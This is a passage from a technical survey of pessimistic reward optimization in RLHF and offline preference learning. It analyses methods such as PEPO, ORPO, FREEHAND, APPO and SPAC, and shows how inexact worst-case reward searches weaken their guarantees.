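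Taking the lowest score for each response separately can make the adversary more lenient when the models' scores are offset by different constants. Suppose one model scores the policy's response at 1.0 and the reference's at 0, while another gives them 0.5 and −1. The policy's advantage is 1.0 under the first model and 1.5 under the second, so the worst case is 1.0. The lowest scores for the two responses are 0.5 and −1, which give an advantage of 1.5. PEPO avoids this by centring each model's implied reward on its average over responses from the other subsets. The theoretical version also handicaps each model as though the response had lost two more comparisons.

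The proof needs only the weaker requirement that the estimated advantage of each response over the average response in the data not exceed its true advantage. If each member has a fixed chance of erring on the low side, the probability that all L err on the high side falls exponentially with L. To cover every prompt and pair of responses at once with probability 1 − δ, Barla and colleagues require

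L ≥ 3.5 · log( |X|·|A|² / δ ),

where |X| is the number of prompts and |A| the number of possible responses. For 1,000 prompts with 100 possible responses each and δ = 0.05, this means 67 members. For free text of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, it means about 7,600.

Adding members also leaves each one with fewer comparisons to learn from. The bound on the squared estimation error grows as L²/N, where L is the number of members, so Barla and colleagues recommend the smallest L that still ensures pessimism.

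Their language-model experiments used far smaller ensembles. They trained models with 7 to 34 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, a dataset of preferences between responses from many language models. Under ordinary DPO, the win rate against the initial model rose for the first few epochs and then dropped. Under PEPO, it rose and then levelled off. These PEPO runs used three ensemble members for a Llama model and two for the 7-billion-parameter models. At each method's best epoch, the Llama model trained with PEPO won 76.1% of comparisons, against 70.7% and 69.7% with two other pessimistic variants of DPO. For Mistral, PEPO won 87.2%, against 82.8% and 72.4%. Adding more members made two of the models worse, which Barla and colleagues attribute to each member getting a smaller share of the data.

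Ensembles of two or three members can be useful in practice, but the theorem doesn't explain why, because it requires many more members even for modest tabular problems. The experiments measured win rates rather than how far the ensemble's estimates were from the worst case.

### Gradient search over neural rewards

Ensemble members stay the same whichever policy the developer evaluates. A gradient search adapts to the policy: it starts at the fitted reward and changes the weights in a direction that lowers that policy's value. For linear rewards this is a large advantage. Suppose that the search takes one step along the plain gradient, which points along −x, and extends it to the surface of the ellipsoid. The share of the width it finds is

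|x|² / √( xᵀAx · xᵀA⁻¹x ) ≥ 2√c / (1 + c),

where c is the ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of A, that is, between coverage in the best-covered direction and in the worst. The lower bound is Kantorovich's inequality, and it doesn't depend on d. With c = 100, a single step finds at least 20% of the width, twice what a thousand random members find when d = 1,000. With c = 10,000, however, the guaranteed share is only 2%.

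Stopping the search early causes the most error in poorly covered directions. Suppose the search minimizes the policy's value plus a quadratic penalty, ½uᵀAu, for moving the weights by u away from the best fit. In a direction with coverage a, gradient descent with step size η completes a share 1 − (1 − ηa)^t of its eventual movement after t steps. With η = 0.1, 22 steps complete 90% of the movement where a = 1 but only 2% where a = 0.01, which needs about 2,300 steps to reach 90%. The search is slowest in the poorly covered directions, which also contribute most to the width.

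This unevenness can make an adversary worse than none. In the two-policy example, suppose the search finds 90% of the width for policy A, which is well covered and needs little correction, but only 5% for B. The computed values are 0.82 for A and 1.88 for B, so B leads by 1.06, compared with 1.00 under the fitted reward alone.

With neural rewards, the search can also get permanently stuck at a reward that isn't the worst case. Suppose a reward model contains the term −w·max(0, z − b), where z is a response's length in hundreds of words. The comparisons and the reference policy cover lengths up to 3, while the policy under evaluation writes responses of length 5. If b starts at 6, the term is zero on all of these responses and stays zero under small changes to w or b, so its gradient is zero and the search never changes it. But moving b to 3 would lower the policy's reward by 2w without changing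 any prediction on the data. If w can be as large as 10, the adversary misses a drop of 20. The same search could have found this drop if b had started at 4.

A third problem arises when the adversary searches a smaller class than R. To save computation, a developer might update only the last layer of a reward model or a small set of added weights. Even the exact minimum over that class can be far above V(π). In the linear case, after the ellipsoid is rescaled to a sphere, optimizing exactly over k random directions out of d finds about √(k/d) of the full worst-case reduction in value, which is 22% for 50 directions out of 1,000. More gradient steps would not raise this share, and convergence within the smaller class does not show how much lower the value could go outside it.

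No fast general method can find the worst-case reward exactly unless P = NP. The simplest confidence set contains every network that ranks all the recorded pairs correctly. If the policy always gives one of two new responses and the reference always gives the other, the inner step must determine whether any network in this set ranks the new pair in a given order. A method that solved every such problem quickly could fit any data set the network can fit, by adding one comparison at a time. Blum and Rivest proved that deciding whether even a network of three threshold units can fit a given data set is NP-complete.

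We can't infer from this worst-case result how large the gap is in an ordinary training run. Large networks usually fit their training data easily, and it may often be just as easy to find a reward that both fits the data and gives a policy a low value. But Liu and colleagues expect neural rewards to make the inner problem "significantly harder" than in their own method, because developers may have to alternate between training the policy and the adversary. They leave a scalable solution as an open problem.

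### Exact formulas with estimated inputs

A formula removes the need to search for the worst-case reward, but its answer is only as accurate as its inputs. The ellipsoid formula uses the inverse of A, which gives the most weight to the directions with the least coverage. Suppose A has coverage 1 in one direction and 0.01 in another, and x = (1, 1). The norm is √(1 + 100), or about 10. If a developer drops the second direction to save memory, the norm falls to 1 and the adversary finds only about a tenth of the width. Liu and colleagues warn against this kind of approximation in the linear version of their method, because removing small eigenvalues can severely distort the worst-case reward.

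Their main method shows the same problem in a more general setting. They start from a proxy reward P, an imperfect stand-in for the true reward, and assume that its correlation with the true reward is ρ on the behaviour of the reference policy. The uncertainty set contains every reward with that correlation and a fixed mean and variance under the reference. We can set the mean to 0 and the variance to 1, and scale P in the same way. Every reward in the set then has the form

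R = ρP + √(1 − ρ²) · W,

where W has mean 0, variance 1 and no correlation with P under the reference policy. The adversary can choose only W.

Let L(s, a) be the occupancy ratio: how often the policy takes action a in situation s, divided by how often the reference policy does. The policy's value is E_π[R] = E_ref[L·R]. To minimize it, the adversary removes from L its average and the part that varies with P, and sets W proportional to the negative of what is left. The worst-case reward therefore penalizes actions that the policy takes more often than the reference does, apart from what the proxy explains. The result is

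V(π) = ρ·E_π[P] − √(1 − ρ²) · √( χ² − E_π[P]² ), with χ² = E_π[L] − 1.

Like the ellipsoid formula, this is an estimated value minus a penalty for leaving the covered region. It is exact if the policy stays within situations and actions that the reference also visits. Elsewhere, L is infinite and nothing constrains the reward, so the worst case has no lower limit.

In most environments, L is unknown. Liu and colleagues estimate it with a discriminator, a network d(s, a) that learns to tell the policy's behaviour from the reference's by minimizing

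E_ref[log(1 + e^d)] + E_π[log(1 + e^(−d))].

At the exact minimum, d = log L. Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), an earlier method by Laidlaw and colleagues, also uses a discriminator and maximizes the proxy reward minus a multiple of √χ². Liu and colleagues examined ORPO's original code and found that the discriminator received only a few gradient updates in each round of policy training. In a traffic simulation, the discriminator's loss stayed at about 1.4 throughout.

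A discriminator that outputs zero everywhere has a loss of 2 log 2, or about 1.39, and implies a ratio of 1 for every action. The estimated χ² is then zero, so the penalty disappears. A discriminator stuck near this loss barely distinguishes the two policies, so the penalty does little to discourage behaviour that the reference policy never shows.

To isolate the effect, Liu and colleagues reran ORPO with a fully trained discriminator and called this version ORPO*. In the traffic simulation, the loss now fell from 1.4 to below 0.2 within a training round. They compared ORPO and ORPO* with their own method, Max-Min, which uses the formula above and trains its discriminator the same way as ORPO*. Returns are relative to the reference policy, in standard deviations of the reward under that policy. Unseen visits are those to situations and actions that the reference policy never visited.

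| Environment | Quantity | ORPO | ORPO* | Max-Min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Unseen visits | 0.038% | 0.018% | 0% |
| Traffic | Worst-case return | −19,600 | −13,500 | −268 |
| Traffic | True return | 16.9 | 10.3 | 12.7 |
| Pandemic | Worst-case return | −5,310,000 | −4,460,000 | −63 |
| Pandemic | True return | −1.04 | 1.18 | 1.25 |
| Glucose | Worst-case return | −27.5 | −8.8 | −1.7 |
| Glucose | True return | 6,000 | 6,300 | 6,300 |
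| Tomato | Unseen visits | 0.025% | 0.003% | 0.001% |
| Tomato | Worst-case return | −1.51 | −1.09 | −1.37 |
| Tomato | True return | 6.28 | 4.00 | 4.56 |

Training the discriminator properly improved the worst-case return in all four environments. It cut the loss by about a third in Traffic and two thirds in Glucose, where the policy controls insulin doses. Unseen visits halved in Traffic and fell to an eighth in Tomato, a small grid world. These results are fairly direct evidence that a poor estimate of L had let the policy adopt behaviour that an accurate adversary would have penalized.

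But the estimate explains only part of the difference between ORPO and Max-Min. In Traffic and Pandemic, moving from ORPO* to Max-Min improved the worst case far more than moving from ORPO to ORPO*, even though ORPO* and Max-Min use the same discriminator training. Their objectives differ. Relative to the proxy reward, Max-Min's penalty coefficient is 1/ρ times as large as ORPO*'s, or about 3.3 times at the correlation of 0.3 that Liu and colleagues chose for Traffic. They also selected each ρ for the best worst-case return, which favours their method because the comparison reports that same return.

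A more accurate adversary did not always produce a better policy under the true reward. ORPO* achieved a lower true reward than ORPO in Traffic and Tomato. In Tomato, its average return was also lower when Liu and colleagues tested the policies on 20 randomly perturbed versions of the proxy. The theory concerns the worst plausible reward, so these results don't contradict it. But a developer who judges the inner step by true return on a few benchmarks could conclude that the weaker adversary is better.

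The reported worst cases are themselves lenient. In the three simulations other than Tomato, Liu and colleagues had to compute them with an estimated ratio. The figures in the table also leave out unseen visits, where the reward could be arbitrarily low. For Tomato, they show that if each unseen visit earns some minimum reward, ORPO* still beats ORPO whatever the minimum is, and Max-Min overtakes ORPO* only if the minimum is below about −13,500 standard deviations. In Pandemic and Glucose, the discriminator detected no unseen visits for any policy. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this may be because it was undertrained or could not recognize rare events. They had stopped its training early in both environments, where longer training brought little improvement. Even so, the total training time in Glucose rose from about 7 hours to 37.

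The discriminator's error has a proven bound. With n samples, the average absolute error in L under the reference policy shrinks as n^(−1/4), up to an approximation term, so halving the error takes sixteen times as many samples. The proof assumes that the discriminator exactly minimizes its loss on the samples and that L stays between two positive constants. The original ORPO code clearly failed the first condition, and any policy that visits unseen situations violates the second. If L can range from 0.01 to 100, the bound's constant factor is about 200,000.

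The inner gap can be large even when the average error under the reference is small. Suppose the reference policy takes some kind of action 0.01% of the time and the trained policy takes it 1% of the time, so that L is 100 there and close to 1 elsewhere. The exact χ² is 0.98. If the discriminator estimates a ratio of 1 for these actions, the average error under the reference is only about 0.01, but the estimated χ² is approximately zero, which removes almost all of the penalty. The average error is small because the reference rarely takes these actions, but they account for nearly all of the difference between the two policies.

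An approximate adversary can also be too harsh. A discriminator can lower its training loss by memorizing which samples came from which policy, and the resulting extreme ratios make the adversary too harsh. A low training loss therefore doesn't show that the ratios are accurate.

Developers avoid part of this problem with language models because they can compute a response's probability under both the policy and the reference. Liu and colleagues therefore used no discriminator in their language-model experiment. They still had to estimate χ² from sampled responses, and a few very large probability ratios can dominate the estimate. If 1% of a policy's responses to a prompt have a ratio of 100, a sample of eight responses misses all of them 92% of the time. The estimate is correct on average, but most individual samples make the penalty too small.

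## What happens when the confidence set is replaced by a penalty?

A developer who cannot search the confidence set R directly can let the adversary choose any reward function, with a penalty for fitting the preference data badly. Zhan and colleagues outline this version of FREEHAND in an appendix as a practical substitute for the exact max-min step. The penalty changes the inner problem, so even an exact solution can give a value different from V(π). If all the penalty's terms are kept, that value can be lower than V(π) but not higher.

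### The penalized objective

Let g(r) = L(r̂) − L(r) be the misfit of a reward, meaning how far its log-likelihood falls short of the best fit. The confidence set contains the rewards in G whose misfit is at most the slack ζ. The Lagrangian method moves this constraint into the objective:

V_β(π) = min over r in G of ( E_π[r] − E_ref[r] + β·(g(r) − ζ) ).

The multiplier β ≥ 0 sets how heavily the adversary is penalized for choosing a reward that fits the data poorly. At β = 0 the adversary can ignore the data, and at a very high β it stays close to the fitted reward.

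The objective in the appendix is E_π[r] − E_ref[r] − β·L(r). It leaves out β·(L(r̂) − ζ), which is the same for every reward and policy, and treats β as a number to set in advance. Zhan and colleagues propose training the two networks by gradient ascent-descent, which updates the policy to raise the objective and the reward to lower it. Each reward step needs only one response from the policy, one from the reference and one recorded comparison. As written, their gradient formula uses the average log-likelihood, while the objective uses the sum over all N comparisons, so a β of 1 in the formula corresponds to a β of 1/N in the objective. Their theorem covers only the version with the constraint.

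### Why the exact penalized minimum is a certificate

Every reward in R has g(r) − ζ ≤ 0, so the penalty term can only lower its value. The minimum of the penalized objective over R is therefore at most V(π). Letting the adversary search all of G can only lower the minimum further. Hence, for every β ≥ 0,

V_β(π) ≤ V(π) ≤ J*(π).

This is weak duality. It makes V_β(π) a certificate, a proven lower bound on the pessimistic value. The argument doesn't use convexity, so it applies to neural networks. It also holds for all β at once, so a developer can try many multipliers and keep the highest bound without any statistical correction. A poorly fitted r̂ doesn't invalidate the bound, because a value of L(r̂) below the true maximum only lowers it.

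The highest such bound over β equals V(π) for linear rewards with a convex set of weights, but it can fall short of V(π) for networks. For example, suppose that G contains only the fitted reward, which gives a policy the value 1, and a reward with misfit 2, which gives it −3. With ζ = 1, only the fitted reward is plausible, so V(π) = 1. The penalized minimum is the smaller of 1 − β and −3 + β, which is at most −1. The penalty in effect lets the adversary mix the two rewards equally, because their average misfit is exactly ζ.

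### Two ways to lose the certificate

The two-policy example shows what can go wrong. Let t be the adversary's distance from the fitted reward, scaled so that the plausible rewards are those with t ≤ 1, and let the misfit be t², with ζ = 1. A policy with estimated value v and width w has value v − wt at distance t. The penalized minimum is at t = w/(2β), which gives

V_β = v − w²/(4β) − β.

For β = 1, the lower bounds are −0.01 for A and −0.56 for B. Both are valid because they are below the pessimistic values, which are 0.80 for A and −0.50 for B. A is selected because its bound is higher.

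The certificate can fail if the adversary solves the penalized problem only approximately. If it covers 30% of the distance to the penalized minimum, it reports about −0.01 for A and 0.20 for B, so B is chosen even though its reported value is 0.70 above its pessimistic value. By weak duality, the exact minimum is below V(π), but a search approaches that minimum from above. The reported number is therefore valid only if the search error is smaller than the margin V(π) − V_β(π), which is 0.81 for A but only 0.06 for B.

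A developer can also lose the certificate after a perfect search, by reporting only the value under the reward found and dropping β·(g(r) − ζ). If that reward lies strictly inside R, the dropped term was negative, and the number left is at least V(π). If it lies outside R, the number falls below V(π). A single β can produce both errors:

| β | Policy | Pessimistic value | Full penalized bound | Value under the reward found |
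|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.80 | −0.01 | 0.98 |
| 1 | B | −0.50 | −0.56 | −1.13 |
| 4 | A | 0.80 | −3.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | B | −0.50 | −2.39 | 1.22 |

At β = 4, the adversary moves less than a third of the way to the edge of the plausible set for B, so the value in the last column is 1.72 higher than B's worst-case reward.

Dropping the penalty and the constant doesn't affect the policy's gradient steps, because neither term depends on the policy. It does matter when the developer compares finished policies, picks a checkpoint or publishes a number. A developer who keeps the penalty but forgets the constant can correct the number by subtracting βζ.

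### A valid bound can still choose the wrong policy

With β = 4 and an exact search, the full bounds are −3.00 for A and −2.39 for B. Both are valid, but the method returns B, even though A guarantees 0.80 and B may be worth −0.50. Both bounds subtract the same β, so the ranking depends only on v − w²/(4β). A fixed multiplier therefore penalizes the squared width, whereas exact pessimism penalizes the width itself. The method returns A only if β is below about 1.55.

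The bound is exact when β = w/2, which is 0.1 for A and 1.25 for B, so no single β makes it exact for both. At any other value, the bound lies below V(π) by (β − w/2)²/β, which at β = 4 is 3.80 for A and 1.89 for B. Because the bound is too low, the guarantee weakens by the size of the error at the comparator, which is 3.80 if the comparator is A.

The guarantee relative to the reference also weakens. The reference has value zero under every reward, so the adversary's best choice is r̂, and the reference's penalized bound is −βζ. A policy that maximizes V_β is therefore guaranteed only a true value of at least −βζ, compared with at least zero under the exact method.

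Optimizing β separately for each policy removes these losses in the example, where the bounds become 0.80 and −0.50 and A wins. In principle, the developer should raise β if the reward found fits worse than ζ allows and lower it if the reward fits better, because the slope of V_β(π) in β is that reward's misfit minus ζ. V_β(π) is concave in β even for neural rewards, because it is a minimum of straight lines. But each comparison of the misfit with ζ requires finding the penalized minimum, and optimizing β also removes the margin that might have absorbed a search error. With β = 0.1, A's exact bound is 0.80, and any search error pushes the reported number above A's pessimistic value.

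The KL-penalized worst case of Hahami and colleagues needs no search because it has an exact formula, which subtracts s²/(2β) from the mean when the reward is normal with standard deviation s. If the adversary instead has a fixed KL budget ρ, the weak-duality bound subtracts a further βρ, and optimizing β gives a total reduction of s·√(2ρ). The penalty is therefore proportional to the variance when β is fixed and to the standard deviation when β is optimized, the same difference as between penalizing squared width and penalizing width.

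### Fixed multipliers in practice

Zhan and colleagues took the idea of a penalty from *RAMBO-RL* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022), in which the adversary alters a learned model of the environment. *RAMBO-RL* starts from the full Lagrangian, which includes the constant and is maximized over the multiplier. It then drops the constant, replaces the distance in the constraint with the ordinary likelihood loss, and fixes the multiplier, which Rigter and colleagues found to work well with little tuning. The weight in the resulting objective multiplies the adversarial term, so it corresponds to 1/β.

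For each dataset they tried three settings, two with a weight of 0.0003 and one with a weight of zero, and reported the one that scored best in the real environment. A weight of zero removes the adversary, and it worked best on some datasets. Over twelve simulated locomotion datasets, the total score was 826 when the setting was chosen this way, 786 when a heuristic chose it from offline training alone, and 694 without adversarial updates. The penalty clearly helped, but these scores don't measure how far any reported value was from the worst case.

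Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) apply the same method to language models in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*. They fine-tune a reward model to minimize the relative score of the responses it would select from several samples, plus β times its prediction loss on the preference data. On a summarization task, selecting responses with the fine-tuned model raised the win rate against human-written summaries from 32.0% to 39.2%. Xu and colleagues say they want a tight lower bound on a policy's true performance. However, their objective has no slack ζ, and the score under the resulting reward, like the numbers in the last column of the table, can lie above or below the pessimistic value.

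### Why APPO changes the loss

Kang and Oh, in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, reject the plain likelihood penalty, arguing that a penalty without the Lagrange multiplier doesn't give a statistical guarantee.

Suppose that the adversary changes the reward gaps on the data pairs by a typical amount Δ. Near the best fit, the log-likelihood falls by about aNΔ², where a is at most 1/8 under the Bradley-Terry model. The comparator's value can fall by up to CΔ, where C is the coverage coefficient. Trading these off, the adversary can undervalue the comparator by about C²/(4aβN). The true reward may itself have misfit up to ζ, which can inflate the returned policy's value by βζ. The shortfall is then at most about

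C²/(4aβN) + βζ.

With C = 0.5, a = 1/8, ζ = 5 and N = 10,000, a multiplier of 1 on the summed log-likelihood gives a bound of 5, because the adversary hardly moves from the fitted reward. A multiplier of 1 on the average log-likelihood, which is the penalty Kang and Oh consider, gives 0.5. More data don't lower this bound, because the adversary can still move just as far from the fitted reward. The best multiplier on the sum is about 0.003, which gives 0.03 and restores the 1/√N rate. A fixed multiplier can therefore work, but it has to be set in proportion to 1/√N, and the right value depends on C, which the developer doesn't know.

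Kang and Oh's algorithm, APPO, uses a penalty that grows linearly from the start. Its trajectory-pair loss is

E(r; r̂) = average of | (r(τ₀) − r(τ₁)) − (r̂(τ₀) − r̂(τ₁)) |

over pairs of trajectories (whole sequences of steps) from the data-collecting policy. The loss compares two reward functions, so it needs no preference labels and can use unlabelled trajectories. The adversary minimizes the policy's value relative to the data plus λ·E(r; r̂).

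The theorem requires λ to exceed a coverage constant C_TR, the largest ratio of a trajectory's probability under the optimal policy to its probability under the data-collecting policy. Above this threshold, lowering the optimal policy's value by some amount raises the penalty by at least as much, so the adversary gains nothing from undervaluing that policy. But with a squared loss, a small enough change always lowers the value by more than it raises the penalty.

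With an absolute penalty λt, the adversary in the two-policy example either stays at the fitted reward or moves as far as the reward class allows. If λ = 1, it leaves A at its fitted value, because each unit of distance lowers A's value by only 0.2. Each unit lowers B's value by 2.5, so for B the adversary moves as far as it can. If the limit is t = 2, B's penalized value is 2 − 5 + 2 = −1, and A wins with 1. If λ = 3, the adversary doesn't move for either policy, and B wins with 2. The weight must be high enough that the adversary leaves the policy worth competing with at its fitted value, and low enough that it still lowers the values of the others.

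The theorem's error bound also grows with the weight. The true reward differs from the fitted one by an average of ε_r on the data pairs, so its penalty is λ·ε_r. This term has the same role as the constant βζ. Subtracting an upper bound on it from the exact penalized minimum gives a valid lower bound on the policy's true value. Kang and Oh therefore ask for a weight just above C_TR, up to a constant factor.

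### What tuning the weight does to the theorem

In their experiments on simulated robot tasks, Kang and Oh place λ on the adversarial term instead and set it to 0.03. This is equivalent to a weight of about 33 on the trajectory-pair loss, so the condition becomes C_TR < 33. The match is rough because the practical version uses 25-step segments and discounted rewards. But if a policy is 15% more likely than the data-collecting policy to take each of 25 steps, C_TR already reaches about 33.

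Nobody can check the condition from the data, because C_TR depends on the unknown optimal policy. If the weight is too low, the adversary can gain by undervaluing the optimal policy, and the proof leaves a term (C_TR − weight)·E(r; r̂) that more preference data need not shrink. The developer can instead take the weight as given, but the guarantee then covers only comparators whose probability ratio is below 33, and the optimal policy may not be among them.

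Kang and Oh report that APPO learns over a wide range of weights, but that tuning the weight improves performance and stability. With the weight fixed at 0.03, APPO's average rank over 16 task settings was 2.1, against 2.3 for the best baseline, which trains on the same learned reward without an adversary. Results varied widely by task. With 500 comparisons, APPO succeeded in 64% of trials on one button-pressing task where the baseline almost never did, but in only 27% on a sweeping task where the baseline reached 87%. One weight may not suit both tasks, though the two methods also differ in other ways.

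Weak duality holds for every β, so choosing β to maximize V_β(π) keeps the certificate valid. There is no such guarantee when λ is chosen by success rate. That method uses measurements of true performance that the preference data don't contain, and the weight with the best benchmark score may be well below C_TR, or so high that the adversary's reward barely differs from the fitted reward.

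## What do published proofs assume about the inner step?

The penalized minimum is a certificate only if the adversary reaches it, and the FREEHAND guarantee assumes an exact minimum over R. Later methods with both a theorem and an implementation for neural networks include APPO (Kang and Oh, *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*), SPAC for language models (Ji, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024, *Self-Play with Adversarial Critic*), PbPO (Jia, 2025, *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization*), and PET, a pessimistic fine-tuning of reward models (Xu and colleagues). All four theorems assume the adversary reaches an exact minimum, but in the experiments for all four it takes a limited number of gradient steps.

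| Work | Worst-case reward in the proof | Worst-case reward in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Formula for linear rewards | Same formula, if the features stay fixed |
| Liu and colleagues | Formula, given the exact occupancy ratio | Formula with an estimated ratio |
| Zhan and colleagues, FREEHAND | Exact minimum over R | Suggested gradient steps on a penalized loss |
| Kang and Oh, APPO | Exact minimum of a penalized loss | One gradient step per policy update |
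| Ji and colleagues, SPAC | Exact minimum of a penalized loss | Two epochs per round on an altered loss |
| Xu and colleagues, PET | Exact solution of a min-max problem | One epoch of gradient steps |
| Jia, PbPO | Exact minimum over R, linear rewards | A set number of gradient steps on a penalized loss |
| Li, Zhang and Jiang | Any critic within a stated tolerance | Depends on the procedure that supplies the critic |

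Only the bound in the last row includes a term for the adversary's error. For the other rows, we can work out how an inexact search affects the bound by finding the step where the proof assumes an exact search and including the error there.

### How APPO works

APPO is designed for sequential tasks such as robot control. It fits a reward r̂ to N labelled comparisons and a model of the environment to U separate pairs of unlabelled trajectories. It then runs T rounds. In round t, the adversary looks for a reward r_t that gives the current policy π_t a low value while staying close to r̂ on the data. APPO then updates the policy by shifting probability towards the actions that look best under r_t. It returns the mixture of the T policies, which amounts to picking one at random.

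Evaluating π_t under each candidate reward would normally require running π_t in the environment. APPO avoids this by searching over action-value functions f, where f(s, a) is the total future reward after taking action a in situation s. By the Bellman equation, each f implies a reward for each step, equal to the value of f at that step minus its expected value at the next. The policy's advantage over the recorded behaviour is then the average difference between f at the policy's action and f at the recorded action, summed over the steps of a trajectory. The adversary can estimate this from recorded situations, without new trajectories.

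Write J(π, r) = E_π[r] − E_ref[r], so that J*(π) = J(π, r*). The adversary's loss in round t is

ℓ_t(r) = J(π_t, r) + λ·E(r; r̂),

where E(r; r̂) is the trajectory-pair loss, which penalizes departures from r̂. The data give only a sampled version of this loss, which we can call ℓ̂_t.

### What APPO's "optimization error" contains

Kang and Oh split the shortfall of each round's policy against the optimal policy π_c into three parts:

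J*(π_c) − J*(π_t) =
[ J(π_c, r*) − J(π_c, r̂) ] (estimation error)
\+ [ J(π_c, r̂) − J(π_c, r_t) + J(π_t, r_t) − J(π_t, r*) ] ("optimization error")
\+ [ J(π_c, r_t) − J(π_t, r_t) ] (policy regret).

The estimation error shrinks with more labelled comparisons. The policy regret measures how much less reward π_t earns than π_c under the rewards the adversary chooses, and its average over T rounds shrinks as 1/√T. That bound holds "for any sequence of functions", so it doesn't weaken when the adversary solves the inner step poorly.

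Everything we want to know about the inner step is therefore in the middle bracket. Its opening difference, J(π_c, r̂) − J(π_c, r_t), is at most λ·E(r_t; r̂), because the theorem sets λ above the coverage constant C_TR. Adding J(π_t, r_t) completes the adversary's loss, which leaves

"optimization error" ≤ [ ℓ_t(r_t) − ℓ_t(r*) ] + λ·E(r*; r̂).

The last term is again an estimation error. The bracket compares the adversary's loss at the reward it found with its loss at the true reward. Lemma C.3 bounds this difference for a simpler version of APPO that can run its policies in the environment, and Lemma D.1 does the same for the main algorithm. Both lemmas expand it as

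[ ℓ_t(r_t) − ℓ̂_t(r_t) ] + [ ℓ̂_t(r_t) − ℓ̂_t(r*) ] + [ ℓ̂_t(r*) − ℓ_t(r*) ].

The outer two brackets are sampling errors, the differences between the loss on finite data and the loss on unlimited data. In Lemma D.1 they also include the error of the fitted environment model. Any error from the search would appear in the middle bracket, but the proof bounds that bracket above by zero, citing "the optimality of r^t", because r^t minimizes the loss on finite data. So the term that Kang and Oh call optimization error contains no error from numerical optimization. It measures how well the minimizer on finite data does when the loss is computed on unlimited data.

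### Putting the numerical gap back

Let g_t be the amount by which the adversary's sampled loss exceeds its minimum in round t. The middle bracket is then at most g_t instead of zero, and nothing else in the proof changes. The sampling bounds hold for every f in the class at once, so they also cover one at which the search stopped too early. Averaging over the rounds turns Theorem 4.1 into

J*(π_c) − J*(π̂) ≤ estimation error + sampling error + policy regret + (1/T)·Σ g_t.

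Up to constants and logarithms, and with trajectory rewards between 0 and B over H steps, the three published terms are

C_TR·κ·√(H/N), B·H·√(H·T/U) and B·H/√T.

The new term has a coefficient of one, like ε(π̂) in the bound for a single returned policy. If the published terms add up to 0.1 and the search stops 0.5 above the minimum in every round, the guarantee is 0.6, and more data or rounds cannot bring it below 0.5.

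Because APPO returns a mixture, the average gap matters, and a few bad rounds have little effect. If g_t falls as c/√t, the average gap is at most 2c/√T, which shrinks at the same rate as the policy regret. With c = 1 and 10,000 rounds, that is at most 0.02. The theorem could therefore allow a rough search in early rounds, provided the search keeps improving.

The proof could also allow a search that stops anywhere below ℓ̂_t(r*), since it compares r_t only with the true reward. Nobody can check this condition without knowing r*, and the same is true of the weaker condition for a single policy.

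Kang and Oh call the minimization "generally a non-convex problem" but add that gradient methods handle it efficiently when f is a neural network. They describe APPO as the first method of its kind with both statistical and computational efficiency. The claim of computational efficiency is based on experience with training networks, since the paper doesn't bound g_t.

For some function classes, the claim holds without relying on experience. With the policy and the environment model fixed, the reward implied by f is linear in f. The adversary's loss is then a linear term plus an average of absolute values, so the loss is convex in f. If f is linear in known features and its weights range over a convex set, a standard solver can bring g_t below any chosen tolerance.

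The search also requires more data. Each policy depends on all the functions found in earlier rounds, so the sampling error grows with T, and the number of unlabelled trajectories grows as the fourth power of the desired precision. Halving the target error takes about sixteen times as many trajectories, compared with about four times as many for the version of FREEHAND for unknown environments. Kang and Oh present the extra data as a tradeoff for avoiding an intractable optimization. If g_t doesn't shrink, part of that extra data is wasted.

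The implementation takes single gradient steps instead of minimizing the loss in each round. At every step, it draws a small batch of data and updates two action-value networks, a separate value network and the policy once each. Training lasts 250,000 such steps. The implementation also replaces the environment model with the next recorded situation.

The weight λ magnifies small errors in the training loss. Kang and Oh's setting of 0.03 corresponds to a weight of roughly 33 in the theorem, so a training loss 0.01 above its minimum means a g_t of about 0.33. A training curve could therefore look flat to two decimal places while the error is still large enough to matter in the bound. The published experiments compare success rates, and g_t can't be determined from those.

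### Penalties based on the spread of plausible rewards

Pace and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, choose which comparisons to ask for using offline data. According to Kang and Oh, they obtain pessimism from an explicit penalty, the largest disagreement between any two plausible rewards about a trajectory:

u(τ) = max over r₁, r₂ in R of | r₁(τ) − r₂(τ) |.

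They use a similar penalty for disagreement between plausible models of the environment. Computing u(τ) exactly requires a global optimization over R for each trajectory, which Kang and Oh describe as intractable for general function classes. A search that misses an extreme reward underestimates the disagreement, so the penalty is too small.

This penalty has a margin for search error that the max-min rule lacks. Suppose a developer subtracts u(τ) from the fitted reward, and the fitted reward lies in the middle of the plausible range, as it does for an ellipsoid. The true reward can then be at most half of u(τ) below the fitted reward, so a search that finds at least half of the full disagreement still gives a valid lower bound. For example, suppose a trajectory has a fitted reward of 2.0 and plausible rewards from −0.5 to 4.5. The exact penalty is 5, which gives −3.0. Finding half of it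 gives −0.5, the lowest plausible reward, and finding 40% gives 0, which is 0.5 too high.

The margin makes the exact penalty too large on well-covered behaviour, where it subtracts twice as much as necessary. The margin is also too small to cover the error from using a small ensemble. By the earlier estimate for linear rewards with 1,000 features, the largest disagreement among five random members is about 3.7% of the full disagreement, far less than the half that would be needed.

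### SPAC: one search finds both the reward and the policy

SPAC brings the same kind of game to language models. In each round, the adversary, which Ji and colleagues call the critic, finds a reward f_t that minimizes

average of [ f(x, y) − f(x, y′) ] + λ · (average prediction loss on the comparisons),

where y is the current policy's response to prompt x and y′ is a recorded response. The policy update then multiplies the probability of each response by exp(f_t(x, y)/η) and rescales.

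Carrying out that update exactly is impossible for a language model, because the rescaling requires a sum over all possible responses. Ji and colleagues get around this by running the update backwards. If the new policy is π_{t+1}, the reward that produced it must have been

f_t(x, y) = η·log( π_{t+1}(y|x) / π_t(y|x) ) + a constant for each prompt.

Both parts of the critic's loss contain only differences between responses to the same prompt, so the constant cancels. The developer can substitute this expression into the loss and search directly for the next policy. Any policy the search returns is the exact update for the reward that policy implies. This removes the error of the policy step, but the developer must still search for the worst-case reward, now over the weights of a language model.

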